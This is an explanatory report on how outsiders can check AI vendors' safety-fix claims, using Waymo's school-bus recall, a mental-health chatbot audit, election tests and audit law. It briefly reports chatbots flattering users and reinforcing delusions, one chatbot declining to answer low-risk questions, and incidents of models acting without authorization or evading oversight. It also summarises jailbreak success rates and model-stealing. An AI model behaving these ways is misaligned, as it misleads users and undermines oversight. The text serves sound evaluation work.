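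Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how they predicted the behavior of other road users. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17. It filed the recall on December 10, when every car already had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports the company's claim that, after the fix, its cars performed better than human drivers in this situation.

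Five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo had written that software updates were in place. The district's letter argues from this that the fix was not working, but some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix.

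Later violations don't have this problem. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports one on December 1. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transportation director says two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24, five more than in the November letter.

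These five violations show that the cars could still pass a stopped bus after the repair. It is harder to say whether they did so less often. The 19 earlier violations occurred over about 12.6 weeks and the five later ones over about 8.3, so the weekly number fell by 60%. But if schools were closed for three of the later weeks, for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, the number per school week fell by only about 38%. With counts this small, a drop at least that large would happen about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

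Violations should also be measured per encounter between a Waymo car and a stopped school bus rather than per week, because the number of encounters depends on how many cars are on which streets at what times. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo on December 3 how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus. The recall report doesn't include that figure. Waymo's chief safety officer mentioned "thousands" of encounters a week across the country in a statement that Education Week (2026) quoted. At 1.5 violations a week in Austin, the failure rate would be 1.5% if 100 of those encounters were there and 0.15% if 1,000 were.

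The comparison with human drivers has the same gap. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by people. Nobody can tell from 7,000 and 24 whether people or Waymo cars are safer without knowing how often each met a stopped bus.

### Which failures count

Waymo's recall report attributes 12 citations to the faulty software, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among them. Some of those may have had other causes, and others may not have led to a citation. NHTSA's definition is broader and includes any case in which a car passes a school bus whose stop arm is out, whatever the reason.

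*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, describes an incident on the morning of January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This was another failure by NHTSA's definition, but it isn't evidence that the recalled defect had returned, because Waymo could have repaired that defect completely and a wrong answer from an assistant could still have led a car to pass a school bus.

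On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA's filing marks the total number confidential.

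Even if the fix reduced the weekly rate of incidents, most of them could still have come after it, because that period was much longer. The faulty software reached most cars in mid-September, about nine weeks before the installation of the fix ended. By November 2026 there had been perhaps 36 more school weeks. If the agency's count covered that whole period and the weekly rate had never changed, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If the true share was 60%, the weekly rate fell by more than 60%.

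Waymo replied that it had received no citations for passing school buses since March. St-Pierre (2026) also reports this statement in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If the statement is true, it is better evidence for the company than anything in the winter record. At the winter rate, Austin alone would have had about 18 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks since March, so luck can't explain a count of zero. This inference assumes that the cameras and the police worked as before and that Waymo's cars met as many school buses. The lack of citations also doesn't show that the November update was responsible, because Waymo says it has kept improving the software.

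### 20,000 conversations with a mental health chatbot

A chatbot company can compile the kind of record that Austin lacked, because it has the conversations in which nothing went wrong as well as the failures. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents such a record for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. Four of the six researchers work at Slingshot, which benefits if Ash looks safe. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University.

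The researchers first gave Ash and three GPT-5 models four published tests. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, each repeated 100 times, Ash gave a harmful answer 0.4% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5 and 29% for GPT-5.2. When the tester added "This is for a presentation", Ash's rate rose to 10%, close to GPT-5's 13%. With the same line added, Ash's rate on eating disorders rose from 8.4% to 18%. Its rate on substance use was 9.9% without the line. Two of the other tests were so easy that nearly every answer from every model was safe.

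The remaining test counted direct answers to 30 questions about suicide. Ash answered directly 11% of the time, and the GPT-5 models did so 54% to 68% of the time. But Ash also avoided a direct answer about 95% of the time on questions clinicians had rated very low risk, so its low score partly reflects a failure to answer harmless questions directly. The study's abstract is also somewhat flattering to Ash, because the range it gives for general-purpose models on suicide and self-harm, 29.0% to 54.4%, leaves out GPT-5's 12%.

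To audit real use, the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share them. A language model graded each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury. Ash has a separate classifier that checks for the same signs and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects them. Psychologists read the conversations that the grader had flagged but the classifier had not.

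| Step | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the grader | 800 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 456 |
| Missed by the classifier and read by psychologists | 344 |
| Confirmed signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury | 80 |
| No crisis resources from Ash either | 3 |

All three failures involved self-injury. Stamatis and colleagues consider them edge cases. In one, Ash calmed the user without naming a crisis service, but it had named one a week earlier and named one again three days later.

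The failure rate depends on which conversations are counted. Three failures in 20,000 conversations is 0.015%, but most of those conversations had nothing to do with self-harm. The study's headline rate is 0.38%, or 3 in the 800 flagged conversations. Excluding the 264 of those in which the psychologists found no sign of risk, the rate is 3 in 536, or about 0.56%, which is the closest of these figures to the risk for someone who brings up self-harm. Among the 80 conversations that the classifier missed, where the user depended entirely on Ash's own reply, the rate is 3.75%.

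The audit of real use measured something different from the tests, where Ash's harmful-answer rates reached 18%, so comparing the two doesn't show that Ash did far better in use. The tests used the model without its classifier, and many of the prompts asked for dangerous content. The audit covered the whole product and counted a failure only when the user received no crisis resources, so a reply that combined a hotline number with bad advice would have passed.

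The audit can also only undercount the failures it was looking for, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody checked the 19,200 conversations that the grader didn't flag. If one in 1,000 of those contained an unanswered sign of self-harm, there would be 19 more failures. Clinicians could have reduced this uncertainty by reading a random sample, though even if they found no failures in 3,000 conversations, there could still be about 19 in the rest.

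The figures also don't show that Ash improved between September and December, although failures fell from three to zero. In September, psychologists read a conversation if the grader had flagged it in at least one of four runs. In December, they read it only if the grader had flagged it in at least three. The stricter threshold would have reduced the number of failures found even if Ash hadn't changed, and a fall from three to zero could easily be due to chance.

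Still, the audit found behavior that a tester would be unlikely to invent. One user devised a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of danger. The classifier missed the later messages in this code, but the model decoded them and offered crisis resources.

### Three ways to collect conversations, and what each leaves out

A vendor can monitor its own traffic by running a classifier on every conversation or on a random sample, as OpenAI presumably did for its production estimates. The count includes only failures that the classifier recognizes. Ash's classifier missed at least 80 of 536 relevant conversations (15%), which the researchers know only because they used another grader. The problem is worse if the vendor uses the same classifier to block harmful replies and to count them. Any failure that gets past the filter is then also missing from the count, so the vendor's figures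 will make it look as if the filter blocks everything.

Privacy-preserving analysis lets a vendor study conversations without its staff reading them. In one design, a language model summarizes each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only groups that include a minimum number of users. The minimum protects individuals but hides rare failures. If seven people received dangerous advice about the same two drugs and the minimum is 50, staff won't see that group. For a failure the vendor already knows about, a better method is to have the model grade every conversation against a written criterion and report only the totals. Both methods miss conversations that the vendor has promised not to keep, and business customers with strict privacy terms may use the chatbot differently from everyone else.

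Outsiders can ask users to donate their transcripts. The delusion studies by Mehta and Moore used transcripts from 18 or 19 people who had come to harm or shown delusional thinking. Such donations show in detail how a failure develops, but they overrepresent heavy users and bad outcomes and omit the millions of conversations that went well. Ash's opt-in transcripts could be biased in the other direction, since people may be least willing to share their most painful conversations.

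A panel recruited before anything goes wrong would avoid much of this bias. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen users agree to donate every conversation they have about combining medicines, and each has ten. Those 10,000 conversations should contain about ten failures at the old rate and one at the promised limit, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. But people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and may write more carefully when they know someone will read their messages.

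### Incident reports

Vendors also publish accounts of individual failures. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behavior, and released six reports with it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the framework covers cases where models acted without authorization, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight.

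Outsiders can learn from such reports that a kind of failure is possible, and other companies can look for it in their own models. The reports are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because six incidents could be many or few, depending on how much the models did in that time and how closely OpenAI was watching. A company that improves its monitoring will probably disclose more incidents, and could look worse than a competitor that hardly checks. Dangerous medical advice doesn't resemble any of the three examples, so a vendor could follow a framework like this one without ever reporting such advice.

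State laws require vendors to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Both laws target catastrophes. California's definition includes injuries caused by a model that escapes its developer's control. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to 100 people a day in separate conversations would ordinarily not qualify.

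The public also learns little from the reports that vendors have to file. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will instead publish anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. A report has to include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and a short description, but not how many users or conversations the system had.

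## What access outside testers need

Only the vendor knows the total number of conversations from which a few incidents were reported, so outside testers who need that number have to ask for it. An ordinary account is enough to answer some other questions about a fix. With one, a tester can prove that the medicines chatbot still gives dangerous advice, but would struggle to show that it does so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

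### What each level of access can answer

| What the tester has | Question it can answer | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Can the failure still happen to a user? | Very low failure rates, because testing by hand is slow |
| The developer interface | How often does the model fail on thousands of questions? | The effect of the app's own filters, router and memory |
| Permission for heavy or hostile use | Is the rate below the promised limit, and how hard is a failure to provoke? | How often real users send such inputs |
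| Token probabilities | How likely is one particular dangerous answer? | Dangerous answers that nobody thought to check |
| The old and new versions side by side | Did the failure rate fall? | Whether the test questions resemble real use |
| Logs with exposure counts | How often do real users meet the failure? | Failures that the grader doesn't recognize |
| Weights and training records | What did the vendor change, and did that remove the cause? | How the rest of the product behaves |

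Outside testers who use the public product are testing what people really use, but different users may get different responses. States United's *AI and Elections* describes 402 responses to voters' questions, collected in January and February 2026 from a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browser session, and Google's AI on an account with a history of browsing election-skeptic pages. A tester who used only fresh accounts could not tell whether such a history affects the responses.

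If a person needs two minutes to paste in each message by hand and save the reply, 30,000 conversations of ten turns take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A program can send the same messages through the developer interface in days.

Running many tests can get a tester's account suspended partway through, because a search for dangerous advice looks like misuse to the vendor's monitoring system. Suspensions can also distort the result. If the vendor closes accounts after dangerous conversations and the tester leaves out the unfinished accounts, the tester will undercount failures.

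Testers need token probabilities mainly for methods that estimate very low rates. During a gradual release, outside testers can briefly compare the old and new versions, because some accounts still get the old one after the announcement. The results will mislead them, however, unless they can tell which version produced each response.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) uses conversation logs to measure how often people make election-related requests. The company analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations and made requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002%. If all 250,000 were a random sample of US conversations, 0.002% is about five requests, and the true share could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. Outsiders could not have produced either figure by testing,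 because both depend on what users ask. Because the figures measure only requests, Anthropic would also have to grade Claude's replies to get a failure rate.

Training records can change how testers should interpret a good score. If the medicines vendor trained its chatbot on the 30 drug combinations that users had complained about, a perfect score on those 30 proves very little, and only the records would show that the vendor had done this. If testers also had the weights of both versions, they could undo the suspected change and see whether the failure comes back.

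### The same model in two places

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured how differently a model can behave in the app and through the developer interface. They had an open model, Kimi K2, play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 each had 14 of these conversations in the app and 14 through the developer interface. Research assistants pasted every message into the app by hand. OpenAI's documentation described the two developer versions as meant for evaluating the models behind ChatGPT, so a tester would have expected them to behave like the app.

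ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the developer interface as it did in the chat window. In the chat window, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller, and the chat window did somewhat worse.

These differences affect any estimate of how much OpenAI improved its product. In the chat window, ChatGPT-5 showed a third as much negative behavior as ChatGPT-4o, a reduction of about 67%. The combined figures imply that a comparison through the developer interface would have shown a reduction of more than 80%. A tester who used that interface would have correctly found the newer model better but overestimated the improvement for users.

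With 14 conversations in each group, the study could detect only large differences. Its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviors), but the main results stayed the same when GPT-5 did the grading. The researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats, so their results don't cover the effects of memory.

They found another problem when they compared their results with earlier ones. In mid-August 2025, the developer of Spiral-Bench, the test they had adapted, had used the same 14 opening prompts on ChatGPT-5's developer interface and found about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. By early October, positive behavior outweighed negative by a similar margin. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between those dates, so a difference in the test setup probably doesn't explain the reversal. OpenAI's October 3 update, designed to improve responses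 to distress, may explain it better. If so, the change was an improvement, but the developer version kept the same name, and anyone who relied on that name would have treated two systems as one.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, suggest why the choice of interface matters more for some companies than for others. In May and June 2026, they tried to get harmful content from four consumer chatbots over several messages, and about one attempt in three succeeded. An attack that failed almost every time on one product could work two times in three on another. Claude's protection was in the model, while Meta's was in a classifier that could block a conversation before it started. Testing Meta's model without the classifier would therefore miss much of what protects its users.

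Steel and colleagues call the developer interface a "thin, permissive floor". That fits their results for ChatGPT-4o but not for ChatGPT-5, so a tester can't assume that the developer interface gives the worst case. They also found that one Gemini update left the overall failure rate about the same but made some harms more common and others less common. A vendor could truthfully report that such an update had fixed one harm, while a tester who looked only at the total would see little change.

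### Arguments over election tests

Vendors have used the difference between interfaces to dismiss outside tests since at least 2024. Fortune (2024) describes a workshop at Columbia University where election officials and researchers asked five language models questions about voting. All five got some wrong. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror what users see.

Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a test that avoided this objection. The reporters chose six questions they had already told the companies produced inaccurate answers, and asked them of the free public versions of four chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude still didn't do what their makers' election policies had promised. The test produced only 24 answers, so it could show that the companies had broken their promises but not how often they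 did so.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study by Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, which collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven AI products. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In Spanish, 32% of questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

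Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reported both statements, along with Microsoft's claim that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

The web check is a good answer to Anthropic's objection if it was large enough. When one answer in three is wrong, a few dozen web conversations are enough to show that the problem also exists on the web interface. Showing that the two error rates are within ten percentage points of each other takes about 380 answers from each interface, which a small team can manage by hand.

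If a test of 30,000 conversations through the developer interface finds no dangerous advice, testers can learn directly whether the app is equally safe only by running a test of similar size on the app. They could also compare common features of the two systems' replies, such as how often they recommend a pharmacist, and treat a large difference as a warning that the systems are not the same. Similar results wouldn't show that dangerous advice is equally rare in both.

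For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer a developer version that behaves as much like the app as possible. They point out that nobody outside OpenAI can test at scale how ChatGPT's router moves sensitive conversations to a different model. A vendor that thinks outsiders are testing the wrong system could give them programmatic access to the right one. The vendor should still fix failures that occur only on the developer interface, because other companies build products on it, and their users may have none of the app's safeguards.

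### The case for deeper access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors need more than the ability to send questions and read answers. With access to the model's weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and retrain it to bring out hidden behavior. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents such as training records and the company's own test results.

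Later evidence supports the request for documents more clearly than the request for weights. The best tools in AuditBench didn't need the weights, though Sheshadri and colleagues found some value in looking inside the model. One of the two best internal tools had a second model describe the target's internal activity in words, and the other steered that activity toward confessing. Each worked better than ordinary chatting on 8 of the 14 behaviors. But a tester checking a repair mainly wants the failure rate, and some of the most efficient ways to estimate a very low failure rate require the weights.

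For most repair claims, the vendor's logs, a working copy of the old version and a record of what changed would probably help outside testers more than the model's weights. Together they would let testers measure the failure rate in real use, confirm that it fell and judge whether the repair is likely to cover cases nobody tested, none of which testers could do with the weights alone.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws that includes standard reports, programs through which vendors accept them, and a shared channel for sending each report to every company whose product may have the same flaw. Standard reports would also make fixes easier to check, because each would record the input, the version and the result, and anyone could rerun the test later.

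Outside testing has sometimes led directly to repairs. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* credits the group's research with substantially improving Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. The group's researchers could do much less with other chatbots because they couldn't get the data.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The first level matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers aim in the near term for the second, at which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth,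 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. By this account, no auditor can currently be certain that the system a company provides for testing is the one it sells.

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that test AI systems and might gain from a larger market for audits. One of them is Steven Adler, who had challenged OpenAI to "prove it". Their financial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to ask what a given audit would add beyond cheaper tests by people with ordinary accounts.

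### What vendors could lose

Conversations about medicines reveal people's illnesses, and deleting names doesn't make the conversations anonymous. Before releasing their excerpts of up to 20 messages, Moore and colleagues used software to replace identifying details. Eight researchers then read candidate excerpts and removed what the software had missed. Doing the same for 30,000 conversations would take far more people, and some readers might still recognize a user from the story alone.

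Alternatively, the vendor can keep the conversations and let outsiders decide what to study in them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial of this approach in spring 2026. Three research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data for them with its privacy-preserving analysis tool, and the groups analyzed the results independently. Anthropic also audited everything it shared for privacy and decided to publish the aggregate data. It believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

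Anthropic chose the groups and ran the queries, so the researchers had to trust that it had done both correctly and on complete data. That required modest trust for a study of how people use a chatbot, but a vendor's claim to have fixed a harmful behavior requires more, because the vendor has a stake in the answer.

An auditor could reduce the need to trust the vendor by watching it run the query and by planting conversations. Suppose the auditor holds 500 conversations from ordinary accounts in one day, each containing the same odd phrase. The auditor waits until afterward to ask the vendor to count that phrase in a 10% random sample of the day's traffic. The count should be about 50, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. A count of zero would mean that the sample had left out some kinds of conversation. The auditor could also check the grader by having the vendor run it on replies that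 experts have already labeled.

Security is a stronger objection to sharing weights than to sharing counts. Stolen weights would give a competitor the product and let a criminal remove its safeguards. Even token probabilities can reveal confidential details of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the developer interface for under $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces.

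The usual way to protect sensitive material is to have auditors work in a secure room on the vendor's premises, on machines from which they can't copy anything, and take away only agreed results. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and having an AI model summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to share directly. A summary could work for long policy documents, but a summary of test results could easily omit the one conversation in 10,000 that matters, so auditors should at least get exact counts.

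Vendors can protect some trade secrets without a secure room. For example, a vendor that won't reveal its system prompt can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Outsiders can then check, without reading the prompt, whether the audited version is still in use three months later, provided the vendor reports the code honestly.

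When a test has to stay secret until it is used, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the questions and grading rules in advance, then reveal the full text only when the test is over. The vendor can't train on the questions beforehand, and anyone can confirm that the tester didn't change the rules after seeing the answers.

Computing cost is the weakest of the objections. A free test of 30,000 conversations would use less computing than a third of the medicines vendor's daily traffic on that subject. Staff time and keeping a retired model running cost more. The vendor could limit the expense of the retired model by keeping it available only to testers, and only for a few months after announcing a repair.

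Testers also face risks that vendors can remove with little effort. A company's terms may forbid automated use or attempts to produce harmful content, so good-faith testers risk suspension or a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which are promises in law or company policy not to punish good-faith research that follows established practices. They want these to be narrow enough that someone remains liable for any harm. For a tester of the medicines chatbot, a useful safe harbor would cover repeated requests for dangerous advice, protect the accounts involved and allow the tester to publish the findings.

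Research access shouldn't require testers to register every account with the vendor. If the vendor knows which accounts belong to testers, it can send them to a more careful version of the chatbot, either deliberately or because a filter treats them differently. Testers should therefore repeat part of their work from ordinary, unannounced accounts.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Companies usually pay their own auditors, in finance as well as in AI, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even if the auditors are honest, a vendor can mislead just as much by withholding unfavorable results. Suppose the medicines chatbot fails at exactly the promised limit, and the vendor hires five honest auditors to run the 30,000-conversation test separately. Each has a 5% chance of finding no failures, so there is a 23% chance that at least one finds none. If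 the vendor publishes only that audit, readers can get a false impression from an accurate report.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections against this. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting work. They also call for a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the board that Congress created for accounting firms in 2002. They urge research into other ways of paying auditors but don't settle on one. One possibility is a common fund that vendors would pay into without choosing who did the work.

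Funding doesn't always decide the result. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and still published a harsh review of ChatGPT for Teens. Testers who take no money from vendors also have interests. Innovating for the Public Good included questions about attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, and Gardner mentions no equivalent set for Republicans. This doesn't affect the results for questions about how to vote, but it would matter to anyone using the overall error rate.

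The choice of test matters as much as the payment. If the medicines vendor supplies the questions, they may all be neatly worded and about two named drugs, and even an honest auditor will get a flattering result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has selected.

They also want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors before publication, without being able to change the conclusions. This would help in disputes like the one over ChatGPT's parental alerts, which was partly about how long the testers had linked the accounts. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would see the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. For a repair claim, even the shortest public report should give the number of conversations and failures, the criterion, the dates and the version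 tested, since none of these would help a competitor much.

The auditor has to be able to name the model's dated version, the kind of account, and the system prompt and filters in use, or publish fingerprints of them. The two sets of results from ChatGPT-5's developer interface show that a version number alone is not enough. Brundage and colleagues add that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Under that rule, a vendor that rewrote its system prompt the week after an audit could no longer cite the audit as current.

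### What the law required in December 2026

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires vendors to prove that a specific fix works before announcing it. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, mostly aimed at emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. The commission concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments do little, and it recommends that Virginia require companies to disclose enough information for independent oversight.

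Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). It resembles the California and New York laws, which focus on companies' safety frameworks and on catastrophes. An auditor under such a law would probably check whether a company manages severe risks as it says it does, not whether its chatbot still gives dangerous advice about two medicines. An annual audit would also miss most of the changes a vendor makes in a year.

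Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The AI Act lets it appoint independent experts and request access to a model through developer interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can use these powers to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, so it could test a repair as part of a wider case. Vendors don't have to submit each repair for approval.

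Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, in June 2026. The bill would place safety duties directly on chatbots. Steel and colleagues think it is probably right to regulate the deployed system, since companies train the models abroad. This approach would also help with repair claims, because the law would apply to what people use.

US consumer-protection law comes closest to requiring proof. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices in any industry, and its 1984 policy on advertising requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and on what experts in the field would expect. The medicines vendor would have trouble meeting that standard if it advertised a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 after testing 500 conversations.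 A claim that the behavior was "mitigated" is much harder to challenge, so vendors may have a legal incentive to be vague.

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. It sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. With such documents, the agency could compare what a company announced with what its own tests had found, which outside testers can almost never do. The subpoenas don't mean that either company broke the law. The agency has also considered applying consumer-protection law to political bias. The New Republic describes a proposed policy under which a company that steers its chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud.

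States can bring their own cases, as Oregon has done against OpenAI, and a court can order a company to hand over internal records. An earlier case in Texas involved the kind of number a repair claim might contain. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system for summarizing patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the state's attorney general announced a settlement after finding that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The settlement required it either to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure in its marketing or to have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. By the rule of three, an auditor with no earlier evidence would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support a rate below 1 in 100,000.
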